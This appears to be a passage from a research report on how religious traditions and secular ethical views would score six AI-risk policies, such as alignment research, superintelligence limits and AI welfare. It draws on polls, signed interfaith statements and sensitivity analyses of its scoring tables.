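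Respondents rated a single statement, that global warming requires immediate government action to prevent environmental devastation and catastrophic loss of life for future generations. Belief in the Second Coming lowered the probability of strongly agreeing by more than 12 percent, according to Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* The essay's author, who had spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians and running focus groups, points out that people could reject the statement for other reasons. Some of these Christians distrusted government in general. Participants in all nine focus groups thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse, and rejected the prediction because they believed only the Bible foretells how the world will end. Barker and Bearce controlled for distrust of the media, but that would not fully account for either reason.

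The interviews also suggest that belief in the Second Coming seldom produces apathy by itself. In one Pentecostal church, where the pastor preached that the last days were near, members called climate research a waste of money. Most of the other Christians interviewed rejected that reasoning. They expected Jesus to return but still kept bank accounts and sent their children to college.

A broader study, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026), separates beliefs that Barker and Bearce had to treat as one. Billet, White and colleagues developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. Nearly one in three expected the world to end within their lifetime. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen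 at random, and rated its severity and their support for extreme action against it. Extreme action included spending a massive share of the national budget on the problem or imposing martial law (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

| Belief about the end of the world | Associated response to global risks |
|---|---|
| It is near | Sees the risks as more severe and supports extreme action more |
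| Humans will cause it | Sees the risks as more severe and supports extreme action more |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supports extreme action less |
| I have some influence over it | Accepts dramatic government and economic measures more readily |
| It will turn out to be good | Tolerates more risk, yet also supports extreme action more |

The first result contradicts the idea that people who think the end is near stop caring about the future. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes Billet's conclusion that they "care deeply". The Pentecostals who had given up on the climate may have been responding more to the third belief than to the first, since they also thought the end was beyond human control.

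Evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect the world's end to have a divine cause. They may not have been the least willing to act, because expecting a divine cause was associated with less support for extreme action, while expecting the end soon was associated with more, and a person can hold both beliefs. Low support for extreme action can also have reasons other than fatalism. A Catholic who thinks martial law violates human dignity would give the same answer as someone who leaves everything to God.

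The study is only suggestive about AI. Participants were divided among five categories of risk, so only about 280 would have read about technological risks, which included unregulated AI. The published summaries give no separate result for unregulated AI, which is also a much wider topic than extinction. Billet and colleagues assigned the risks at random but could not assign the beliefs, so the associations may have other causes, although they persisted after controls for political conservatism, neuroticism and religious fundamentalism. In the main study, they surveyed only Abrahamic and nonreligious Americans. Petrova notes that belief in reincarnation might change how people think about the end of the world, which is what a tester would most want to ask Buddhists about.

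### Moral concern for robots in the United States and Japan

The best evidence of believers' opinions on artificial minds comes from a survey about cruelty to robots. In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) showed 1,802 American and 1,979 Japanese adults pictures of three humanoid robots. Participants then rated 13 scenes of mistreatment from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable. In one scene, a person repeatedly fired a pellet gun at a robot in the woods.

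The Japanese participants objected more, by 0.54 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average Japanese participant showed more concern than about 70% of the Americans. Ikari and colleagues also measured belief in the supernatural, anthropocentrism (the view that humans are the centre of the world) and animism (treating objects as if they had life or a soul, which they combined with attributing human traits to things). The table gives the association of each with concern for robots, where 0 means none.

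| Belief or value | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Supernatural belief | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | 0.06, direction unclear |
| Animism | −0.06 | +0.19 |

The paper gives the Japanese figure for anthropocentrism as positive, but the text beside it calls the effect negative, so its direction is unclear. Religious belief goes with slightly less concern for robots in a mostly Christian country and slightly more in one with Shinto and Buddhist roots, but both effects are tiny. They disappeared from the best statistical model once it included anthropocentrism and animism. People's beliefs about humanity's place relative to other things therefore predict their attitude to robots better than how religious they are.

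This fits the contrast between the Catholic view that dignity belongs to humans alone and Buddhist concern for any sentient being, but it is weak evidence for either. Ikari and colleagues compared countries without sorting people by religion, and they acknowledge that Japan's image as a "robot nation" may be partly due to deliberate government policy. Animism was no more common among the Japanese participants than among the Americans, so a widespread Japanese belief that machines have souls can't explain the gap.

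The answers also don't show why people objected. Someone may condemn shooting at a robot because the robot itself matters, because it belongs to somebody else, or because cruelty corrupts the person who shoots, a reason close to Kim and Strudler's Confucian argument. Only the first reason implies that the robot has moral status. The study is therefore relevant mainly to intervention 5, research into and protection of AI welfare, and is not relevant to extinction.

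### Polls on AI risk

Pollsters have asked believers about AI more directly, but seldom about catastrophe. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* draws on an online survey of 1,514 American adults in November 2025 and another of 442 Protestant pastors that December. Practising Christians were as likely as American adults overall to call AI a threat (57%), but 13 points more likely to say it was improving their lives (66%). Among pastors, 72% called it a threat. The two groups differ even more over religious uses, since 48% of practising Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually, against 12% of pastors. A statement signed by clergy may therefore overstate how worried their congregations are.

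Age seems to matter at least as much as faith. Barna classed 38% of Generation Z as seeing high risk in AI, compared with 6% of baby boomers. If one denomination's members are much older than another's, a difference in their views could be generational.

A "threat" could also mean a threat to jobs, children or the Church. Lifeway Research (2026) surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least monthly, from 2 to 7 September 2025, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, as were 67% of those with evangelical beliefs. A person could share that concern without ever having considered extinction.

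International polls have a similar limitation. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Roughly half of Americans, Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were mainly concerned. Those countries have very different religious histories, so the figures reveal little about any one tradition. Church Times reports that 57% of the 5,023 Americans in another Pew survey rated AI's risk to society as high. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July of that year and breaks its results down by party, age and use of AI, but not by religion.

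The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll that comes closest to intervention 2 and had a stake in the results, which it published alongside a campaign against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of the Americans polled thought advanced AI would very likely do serious harm to humanity if developers built it without proper safeguards, and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure appears to count everyone except the 5% who supported the current, unregulated pace of development. The 64% is a better measure of support for a conditional halt, because people can want regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

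These polls can't test the verdicts on extinction, because no pollster asked whether humanity's disappearance would be wrong apart from the deaths involved. The polls also mix respondents' predictions with their values. A useful survey would hold the facts fixed, as the test does. Researchers could ask respondents to suppose that a ten-year pause halves the chance of extinction but delays some cures, and then ask whether governments should impose it. A second question could describe a world in which everyone freely stops having children. The answers would test the derived verdicts on Confucian and Ubuntu thought, for which there is hardly any survey evidence about AI.

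### What religious leaders have signed

Signed texts are more precise than polls, but a tester has to read them closely. In 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life led the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which IBM and Microsoft signed. Richardson lists its principles as transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy. Representatives of the other Abrahamic faiths endorsed it later, and a group of Eastern religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. It is the widest interfaith agreement on AI in the record, but the least useful for scoring the six interventions, because a company could honour all seven principles while building a superintelligence.

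*Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal that AI researchers and others addressed to Pope Leo in September 2025, is much more specific. It asks governments not to allow the development of superintelligence until there is clear public consent and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". This conditional prohibition is close to intervention 2 but adds the demand for public consent. The appeal also opposes monopolies over AI's benefits, designs that make humanity "replaceable", and letting AI make life-or-death decisions. It would deny AI systems legal personhood and "rights", and it calls for a binding treaty with an oversight body that can enforce these limits.

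A tester could easily mistake *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) for a religious text. Its drafters describe themselves as a roundtable of people from many backgrounds and faiths. Yet the 18 it names include AI researchers, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the musician will.i.am, and apparently only one cleric, Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Three more people signed it, among them the journalist Maria Ressa. The drafters met during the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, which was organised by St Peter's Basilica and three associations, according to *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV to the Participants* (Leo XIV, 2025). The Pope's speech that day was about war and fraternity.

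On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its own statement, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The institute says the statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Benanti and the American evangelicals Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim among the religious signatories. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim more mildly warned against racing to build them "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves room for building them carefully.

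The next day Moore and Kim signed another text in Rome, this time with Jewish as well as Christian leaders. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reports that the American Security Foundation hosted the summit. Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025) quotes the signatories as writing that protecting human dignity falls to people of faith, "who number more than 6 billion worldwide". The six billion are the people the signatories say have this duty, and not all of them have agreed with the statement.

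Religious bodies have also dealt with AI companies directly. IBM and Microsoft signed the Rome Call, Leo has mentioned his conversations with industry leaders, and in March 2026 American Catholic ethicists filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used in lethal autonomous weapons. Private conversations show only that each side wanted to be heard. The brief is the best evidence for a tester because the ethicists took a side on a specific policy and based their argument on the Vatican's established position.

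### How independent the agreement is

Will Jones, the religion lead at the Future of Life Institute, has spoken at or helped to organise many of these events. The institute runs a programme that helps religious groups express their hopes and fears about AI.

| Event | Main organiser | The institute's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuja, November 2024 | Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders, with the institute | Co-organiser | Agreement that religious leaders should help to steer AI in Nigeria |
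| Nairobi, July 2025 | All Africa Conference of Churches | Supported the meeting; Jones led sessions | Consultation among 25 bishops and archbishops |
| Vatican, September 2025 | Fratelli Tutti Foundation and others | Tegmark was a drafter | Conditional prohibition on superintelligence |
| Haridwar, India, September 2025 | All World Gayatri Parivar | Collaborator | Discussion of AI and Indian faiths |
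| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Organiser | Conditional prohibition on superintelligence |
| Christian and Jewish statement, October 2025 | American Security Foundation | None reported | AI to remain under human control |
| Salt Lake City, November 2025 | Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint group | Supported the group; Jones gave the welcome | Discussion of AI risks in Latter-day Saint theology |

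The institute is open about its role, and some of these leaders might never have met without it. But a tester who counted each event as a separate sign of religious agreement would count the same influence several times. Benanti, Moore and Kim each signed two of the three texts from September and October 2025. The institute also backs other projects, including one to train pastors and imams that the Institute for Security and Technology announced in *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025). Transformer's report *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher.

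Signatures alone also cannot show what share of religious leaders agree with a statement, because the public does not see who declined to sign. If a campaigner approaches 100 leaders and 20 sign, the public sees 20 impressive names and none of the 80 refusals. A campaigner with the opposite aim might get an equally impressive list from the same 100 people.

The meetings were varied, but they are also limited evidence about the six traditions. The bishops in Nairobi discussed how AI might affect African culture, but they met as Christian clergy, so we can't assume their views represent Ubuntu. Moore and Kim are evangelicals, and evangelical thought is not one of the six. Richardson reports that Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders backed the call to ban uncontrollable superintelligence, a list that does not include Muslims, Buddhists or Confucians.

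### Whether religious leaders would have spoken anyway

Defenders of these statements can reply that religious leaders were speaking about AI long before anyone invited them to a workshop. This is true of autonomous weapons. The Vatican opposed them at the United Nations in 2013, and the Future of Life Institute says it was founded in 2014. The institute therefore could not have prompted the Vatican's position, which Pope Francis continued when he later called for a ban.

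Other examples are nearly as good. The Southern Baptists' ethics commission issued principles on AI in 2019, describing it as a tool that must never displace the image of God in people. In 2023, the World Council of Churches called for governments to agree on a shared regulatory standard. Both came before the institute's religious programme began holding events in 2024, though by then its wider campaigns were well known. When presenting his encyclical, Leo XIV (2026) compared his task to that of Leo XIII, who responded to the industrial revolution in 1891. Months before the appeal reached him, he had cited AI to explain his choice of name.

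Neither the Rome Call nor the Southern Baptist and World Council statements, as Richardson describes them, demand a prohibition on superintelligence. The two texts that do either had Tegmark among their drafters or were organised by his institute. At the September meeting Tegmark told Religion News Service, in *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025), that he would be "delighted" by an encyclical making clear that AI should be "our tool, not our master". Eight months later Leo published an encyclical on AI in which he defended slowing down but did not ask for a ban. The Academy's jurists also regulated AI without calling for a halt. The bodies with the most authority and independence have therefore been more cautious about calling for a ban than the campaign statements.

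It would be unfair to dismiss a leader's signature just because somebody asked for it. Most people learn about superintelligence from someone who worries about it, and a bishop who hears the evidence at a workshop may then reason from Christian principles. A tester can look for those principles in what the leader says. Moore wants tools that cure diseases and opposes machines "that nobody knows how to control", and the institute's own staff say much the same. Moore may have sound Christian reasons, but the quoted remarks do not include them, so the remarks add little to what secular campaigners had already argued. The Catholic position on weapons does include such principles, because it rests on an account of moral judgement that the Church applies well beyond AI.

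The same check matters for AI rights, where the apparent consensus is about legal personhood, not moral status. Richardson's draft for the G20 Interfaith Forum, which Jones helped to write, recommends that governments "keep personhood human" and deny AI systems legal personhood. The September appeal has a similar clause. One reason in the draft is that companies might use a machine's legal status to escape liability, and a person could accept this while believing that some machines can suffer. The Dalai Lama, Jecker and colleagues, and the Cree elder Keith Goulet all left open the possibility that artificial minds could matter morally. A tester should record the two texts as opposition to legal personhood, without changing any tradition's verdict on moral status.

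## Scoring six interventions with and without the traditions

Polls and signed statements don't change the traditions' verdicts, which come from their texts and scholars, so a tester can now score the six interventions on all ten views. The scores below are illustrative judgements, and another careful tester would change some of them.

An intervention scores +2 under a view if, by that view's standards, it is a duty or protects against one of the worst outcomes, and +1 if the view supports it less strongly. A mild objection scores −1 and a strong one −2. A score of 0 means the effect was judged to have no clear direction. The three rules of agreement use only the sign of each score, but the sizes show how much support a redesign loses.

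S means silence. A dagger marks a score that rests on the tester's own inference, because nobody in the tradition has judged this intervention or one very like it. The tester makes an inference only where the tradition's principles seem to point one way, and enters S if it would mean weighing one of the tradition's values against another. Strictly, a tester's inferences don't count, so a later check changes every daggered score to S.

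| Intervention | Total utilitarian | Person-affecting | Suffering-focused | Pro-successor | Catholic | Islamic | Buddhist | Confucian | Ubuntu | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment research | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1† | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1† |
| 2. Limits on superintelligence | +2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1† | S | S | S | +1† | −1† |
| 3. Human control of weapons | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1† | +1† | +1† | +1† | S |
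| 4. Limits on AI power | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1† | +1† | +1† | +1† | +2 |
| 5. AI welfare | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | −1† | S | +1 | +1 | +1 | Split |
| 6. No successors | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 | +2 | +1 | S | +1† | +1† | S |

Of the 36 cells for the traditions, 28 have a score, 7 are silent and 1 is split. Sixteen of the 28 scores have a dagger, which means they depend on how the tester read the tradition.

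### Reasons for the contested scores

Nobody objects to alignment research, but several of its positive scores are disputable. The suffering-focused view gets +1 because careless development could cause suffering through conflict between AI systems or their operators, as a commenter on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* noted. However, suffering-focused thinkers might fear that aligned AI would help a civilisation spread suffering through space. The pro-successor view also gets +1, since an AI that nobody understood might kill everyone and leave nothing worthwhile behind.

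The Islamic plus comes from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which requires AI to bring benefit and prevent harm. The test assumes that alignment research prevents harm, so the plus requires only a short inference. The Buddhist plus is more direct because Buddhistdoor presents the bodhisattva as a model of ideal intelligence, which alignment researchers can aim for. Metz (2021), in *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility*, asks how to programme automated systems to follow sound moral norms. He objects to utility maximization as an answer but not to the research itself.

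*Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (Seok, 2024) quotes the saying in the Analects that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a limited tool. Many Confucian scholars conclude that a virtuous machine is a contradiction in terms, because people acquire virtue by living out particular relationships. Seok thinks developers could still train systems in the duties of a friend, adviser or companion instead of programming general rules. They disagree about how far research on virtuous machines can succeed, but neither side gives a reason to stop it.

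The Indigenous plus for alignment research holds only if communities consent to the mines and data centres that researchers need.

Limits on superintelligence are the hardest to score. The person-affecting view scores +1 because the limits end once developers can show that they control superintelligence. The suffering-focused and pro-successor views score 0 because a halt could help or harm the aims of either. Pope Leo defends slowing down but doesn't say that governments should compel it, so that score has a dagger. The Ubuntu score also has one, because Sabelo Mhlambi's preference for slow development, which *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) also describes, is weaker than support for an enforced pause.

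The Indigenous −1 is the least certain score in the table. Under the intervention as written, governments enforce the limits without asking the peoples bound by them, and Kyle Whyte objects to emergency measures imposed that way. But a company that builds superintelligence doesn't ask them either, and Whyte has not applied his argument to AI. A tester who emphasized that comparison could record a plus. There is no verdict from the other three traditions because nobody has weighed the lives a pause might save against the cures it would delay.

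The Buddhist and Confucian scores for human control of weapons rest on old condemnations of killing and on the assumption that human control makes mass death less likely. Indigenous thought yields no verdict because human control would leave the weapons with governments that some Indigenous writers fear.

Intervention 4 limits only AI power that nobody can check, and Mencius expected ministers to correct their ruler, so Confucians could support it while still respecting benevolent authority. For Ubuntu, *Are Certain African Ethical Values at Risk from Artificial Intelligence* describes how companies' use of AI undermines relationality and human dignity. The paper is about the values at risk rather than a law to limit corporate power, so the score keeps its dagger.

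### Counting the interventions that pass

Silent views abstain, and the split stays out of the main count.

| Intervention | Baseline views in favour | All views in favour | Views against, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alignment research | 4 of 4 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | None |
| 2. Limits on superintelligence | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1 |
| 3. Human control of weapons | 4 of 4 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) | None |
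| 4. Limits on AI power | 4 of 4 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | None |
| 5. AI welfare | 4 of 4 (100%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 1 |
| 6. No successors | 1 of 4 (25%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 |

The total utilitarian and person-affecting views favour the limits on superintelligence, as do the Catholic and Ubuntu traditions, which makes four in favour. Three of the ten views are traditions that don't address the limits, so only seven count. Four out of seven is about 57%, so the intervention falls short of two-thirds.

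| Rule | Pass on the baseline views | Pass on all views | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict unanimity | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 to 3 |
| No minus and at least one plus | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 5 to 3 |
| Two-thirds threshold | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 to 4 |

Under the main rule, the milder form of unanimity, including the traditions removes two interventions and adds none. Limits on superintelligence drop out because of a single Indigenous minus score, and AI welfare drops out because of a single Catholic one, both marked with daggers.

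### Protecting artificial minds that may not exist

AI welfare (intervention 5) is the only intervention that every baseline view favours and a tradition opposes. The Catholic denial that machines have experiences would justify a score of zero, not a negative one, because the intervention protects systems only as far as the evidence warrants. If no machine feels anything, no protection is warranted, and nobody loses much.

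The negative score depends on what people would give up to protect AI systems if they got the evidence wrong. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three books on moral concern for other beings and asks whether counting insects and AI systems as sentient would mean sacrificing human interests. A Catholic who regards machines as tools would think it wrong to give up even a minor human interest for one. The editorial director of the Vatican's media has also called it misleading to attribute human characteristics to machines, and a welfare policy might encourage people to do that. These concerns bring the score to −1, though a Catholic who trusted developers to keep protection in proportion could reasonably choose zero.

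Muslim scholars make similar denials about existing systems, but the Academy has only recommended a study of legal personality. That is not support for welfare research, so the Islamic cell still shows no position.

Buddhists disagree more about whether present AI systems are sentient than about whether sentient beings deserve moral concern. An essay in *Tricycle* denies that AI systems are sentient and adds that "Buddhist ethics concerns those who feel." On this view, present systems need no protection, but a machine that could feel would. Simonds (2023), in *Expanding Sentience*, notes that if Mahayana Buddhists counted plants, bacteria and AI among the beings they aim to free, their cosmology and ethics would have to change. Buddhists therefore have an unusually strong reason to want the research half of the intervention.

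By contrast, the Confucian and Ubuntu pluses favor protection. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler reject rights for robots. The Confucian score can still be a plus because intervention 5 requires protection without mentioning rights. It would be a minus if the intervention granted rights.

Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, argues that a machine could in principle reach full moral status under Metz's criterion by taking part in relationships of mutual recognition. On a rival African account, only human beings can be persons, so no machine could qualify even if it reproduced every human function. Wareham calls this arbitrary unless someone can explain what is special about being human. A tester who chose the human-only account would have to change the Ubuntu score to zero or a minus.

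These scores would be easier to interpret if everyone agreed that moral status depends on experience. *Artificial Persons* (2026) observes that both sides of the main public debate assume it does, and defends a more direct route to moral status that doesn't require sentience. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that because nobody can verify an AI system's inner states, an ethical framework that demands verification excludes every current system by design. It proposes basing moral standing on relationships instead.

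Neither argument changes the Catholic score, because Catholics reject the premises. But the arguments show why three traditions that each give the same package a plus could still disagree about it. Someone who bases moral standing on relationships can support protection now, with little need to wait for consciousness research, while a Buddhist who thinks only feeling matters should want the research first.

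Interventions 1 and 5 may also conflict, although each clears the two-thirds threshold by itself. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI system called Antony, who merits moral consideration because it is plausible enough that he will be conscious, and plausible enough that he would matter even if he were not. The paper concludes that there is a strong presumption against aligning him. If that is right, developers cannot fully carry out both interventions on the same system.

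Because the test scores them separately, it would miss this conflict. A tester can catch it by adding a line that scores the two together and states which takes priority. Someone who ranks alignment first would probably keep the Catholic's support for research into safe systems and lose some support from the pro-successor view. Someone who ranks welfare first has to explain what developers may do with a dangerous system that might suffer. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) leaves open the related question of whether destroying an AI system with moral status would be comparable to killing an animal. It also raises the questions of how to weigh AI suffering against that of humans and animals and how to count the systems at risk.

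### Forbidding successors

By contrast, adding the traditions raises the share for the policy against building successors from 25% to 63%, because four of them support it and none objects. Without them, only the person-affecting view supports the policy, because some successors might take over by killing people. The policy scores zero on the total utilitarian and suffering-focused views because its value on both depends on how well the successors would live.

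That is a large shift, but the policy still fails every rule. The pro-successor view's −2 blocks it under both forms of unanimity, and under the two-thirds threshold it is one view short:

5/8 = 62.5%, but 6/9 = 66.7%.

If a single Buddhist scholar derived a plus, six of nine views would favour the policy and it would pass. A minus would leave five of nine, or 56%, in favour. The Indigenous cell could make the same difference. The policy forbids both replacement by killing and a peaceful handover, but the two traditions condemn the first and have no recorded verdict on the second.

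The four pluses are also not equally well supported. Pope Leo says that humanity must never be replaced, whereas the Islamic verdict comes from one scholar's essay. The Confucian score rests on the assumption that robots cannot do for humanity what they cannot do for a family. The Ubuntu score rests on extending a preference for saving humans to the whole species. *The Ethics at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Transhumanism* comes close to supporting that extension, because it applies African relational ethics to machines with a human capacity for moral judgement. But it pairs these machines with humans who enhance their own moral capacities, which is different from replacing humanity.

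Someone might object to letting one unpopular view rule out a policy that so many religious authorities support. A commenter on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* summarized the core of the view as the claim that human extinction might be good if some better kind of being could exist and humans stood in its way. The same commenter warned that such reasoning easily turns into claims of racial superiority, which is a serious reason to be wary of it.

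The veto depends on which views are included. Without the pro-successor view, the policy would pass the milder rule, both on the three remaining baseline views and with the traditions added. Its share would be 5 of 7 (71%), above the two-thirds threshold. It would still fail strict unanimity, because its total utilitarian and suffering-focused scores are zero. A tester who dropped a view after seeing it block a popular policy would be rigging the result, so the honest course is to keep the view, report the failure and state that the policy would pass the milder rule and the threshold without it.

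### Redesigning the interventions that failed

Each redesign needs its own line, and the original stays on the sheet.

- 2b. Governments negotiate the limits on superintelligence with every state and Indigenous nation they would bind. A two-year interim halt lapses unless those parties ratify the limits. They then share access to the medicines and other benefits that permitted AI systems produce.
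- 5b. Researchers investigate whether AI systems can have experiences. Developers have no new duty to protect them.
- 6b. Governments forbid anyone to build an artificial mind meant to displace humanity by force or without people's agreement.

| Redesign | Total utilitarian | Person-affecting | Suffering-focused | Pro-successor | Catholic | Islamic | Buddhist | Confucian | Ubuntu | Indigenous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
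| 2b | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1† | S | S | S | +1† | +1† |
| 5b | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0† | S | +1 | 0† | +1 | S |
| 6b | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1† | +1† | +1† | +1† | +1† | +1† |

In 2b, consent removes the basis for the Indigenous objection. The interim halt is still a problem because somebody has to impose it before everyone has agreed. If that keeps the score at zero, 2b still passes the milder rule, but its share drops from 5 of 7 to 4 of 7, which is below the threshold.

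Shared access addresses a concern that ICESCO raised about its member countries. Its director-general warned that the Islamic world would receive only 2% of AI's global benefits by 2030, but elsewhere the same document gives 2% as the region's expected share of the AI market and describes that estimate as outdated. Unequal access is a reasonable concern whatever the figure. However, ICESCO is an intergovernmental body, and the jurists have still not ruled on a pause, so shared access cannot change the Islamic score from silence to a plus.

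Total utilitarians pay most for these changes. Suppose the original limits would cut extinction risk from 10% to 5%, and the parties to 2b have a 60% chance of ratifying. If we ignore the interim halt, the expected cut is

0.6 × 5 = 3 percentage points,

which is 2 points less than before. With 8 billion people alive, those 2 points mean 160 million more expected deaths. Total utilitarians would add the loss of later generations. Their score drops only from +2 to +1, since a 3-point cut is still far better than none, and the rules of agreement do not register the drop at all. A tester who reported only that 2b won over an objecting tradition would hide its main cost.

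Under 5b, the Catholic objection disappears, because studying a machine does not treat it as a person. The redesign scores one point lower on each of three other views. Suffering-focused and pro-successor thinkers lose the protection they wanted, and the Confucian argument was about how people treat robots, which research alone does not change. Six of eight views (75%) favour 5b, and none opposes it. But this wider agreement comes from dropping protection, so any machine that suffers while the research continues gets no help.

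Supporters of successors can accept 6b because it still allows a peaceful, agreed handover. Pope Leo's position would rule out that handover too, but on his view a partial ban is better than none, so the Catholic score falls only to +1. Buddhist and Indigenous thought now bear on the rule, since both condemn replacement by killing. The share in favour is 7 of 10.

All three redesigns pass the milder rule on the baseline views alone. The traditions supplied the objections that 2b and 5b answer, but they did not enlarge the set under that rule. Under the threshold, 2b and 6b fail on the baseline views and pass once the traditions are counted. 2b goes from 2 of 4 views to 5 of 7, and 6b goes from 1 of 4 to 7 of 10.

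No view rejects alignment research, but pairing it with open public debate about which values developers build in would answer Pope Leo's complaint that a few people decide which morality AI follows. This might turn some weak pluses into strong ones without changing any count. But if researchers had to wait for the debate to finish, the reduction in risk would come later and the total utilitarian score might fall. Holding the debate alongside the research would avoid most of that delay.

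### Flipping the least certain scores

The next table shows the results of changing one score at a time. Each entry gives the number of original interventions that pass before and after adding the traditions.

| Change | Strict unanimity | No minus, at least one plus | Two-thirds threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 3 | 5 to 3 | 4 to 4 |
| Indigenous thought on limits on superintelligence, −1 to +1 | 4 to 3 | 5 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
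| Catholic teaching on AI welfare, −1 to +1 | 4 to 4 | 5 to 4 | 4 to 4 |
| Suffering-focused view on alignment research, +1 to −1 | 3 to 2 | 4 to 2 | 4 to 4 |
| Pro-successor view on alignment research, +1 to −1 | 3 to 2 | 4 to 2 | 4 to 4 |
| Pro-successor view on limits on superintelligence, 0 to −1 | 4 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 4 to 4 |
| Total utilitarian view on the successor policy, 0 to +1 | 4 to 3 | 5 to 3 | 4 to 5 |

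No single flip makes the set grow under either form of unanimity, but either of two flips does under the threshold. The result is especially sensitive to the score for Indigenous thought on superintelligence. If the tester marked it silent instead of −1, 4 of 6 views would favour the intervention, which is exactly two-thirds, and it would pass. Flipping the Indigenous and Catholic minuses together would leave the milder rule with five interventions both before and after.

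The treatment of missing verdicts matters as well. These are the numbers that pass once the traditions are included:

| Treatment | Strict unanimity | No minus, at least one plus | Two-thirds threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as abstention | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Silence as zero | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Silence as minus | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Daggered scores also treated as silence, all abstaining | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The last row, which is the most important check, includes only the verdicts that the traditions' own texts and scholars directly support, and every count returns to its baseline. The shrinkage therefore comes entirely from two objections that a tester attributed to Catholic and Indigenous thought. Both are plausible, but a Catholic theologian and an Indigenous scholar should confirm them before anyone claims that the traditions reject these measures.

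AI welfare clears the two-thirds threshold regardless of how the split over whether AI can be kin is scored. It has the support of 8 of 9 views if the split counts as a plus and 7 of 9 if it counts as a minus. Under unanimity, AI welfare fails either way in the main count because of the Catholic score. With the daggered scores removed, it fails only if the split counts as a minus.

Nearby thresholds make little difference, except that at 60% the successor policy passes and the set grows from four interventions to five. At 75%, the same four pass with and without the traditions.

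Limits on AI power pass in all of these runs. Human control of weapons fails only under the strict rule when silence counts as zero, or under either form of unanimity when silence counts as a minus. Alignment research always clears the threshold and loses unanimity only if one of the two doubtful baseline scores flips. The policy against successors never passes under unanimity while the pro-successor view is in the set.

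### Warning signs of a bad test

ICESCO (2024) presents respect for human dignity as one of the values of the Riyadh Charter, and the Vatican also makes dignity central to its teaching on AI. Both could sign a treaty that protects dignity, as could most Confucian and Ubuntu scholars, but they would disagree about who has it.

| Account of dignity | A newborn | A cruel adult | A machine with close human ties |
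|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Yes | Yes | Not today's machines; later ones unsettled |
| Islamic, from the honour given to the children of Adam | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confucian, on Peimin Ni's reading | Has the potential | May have lost it | Possibly, if capable of virtue |
| Ubuntu, on Metz's theory | Has only partial moral status | Usually yes | Possibly, if its life can go well or badly |

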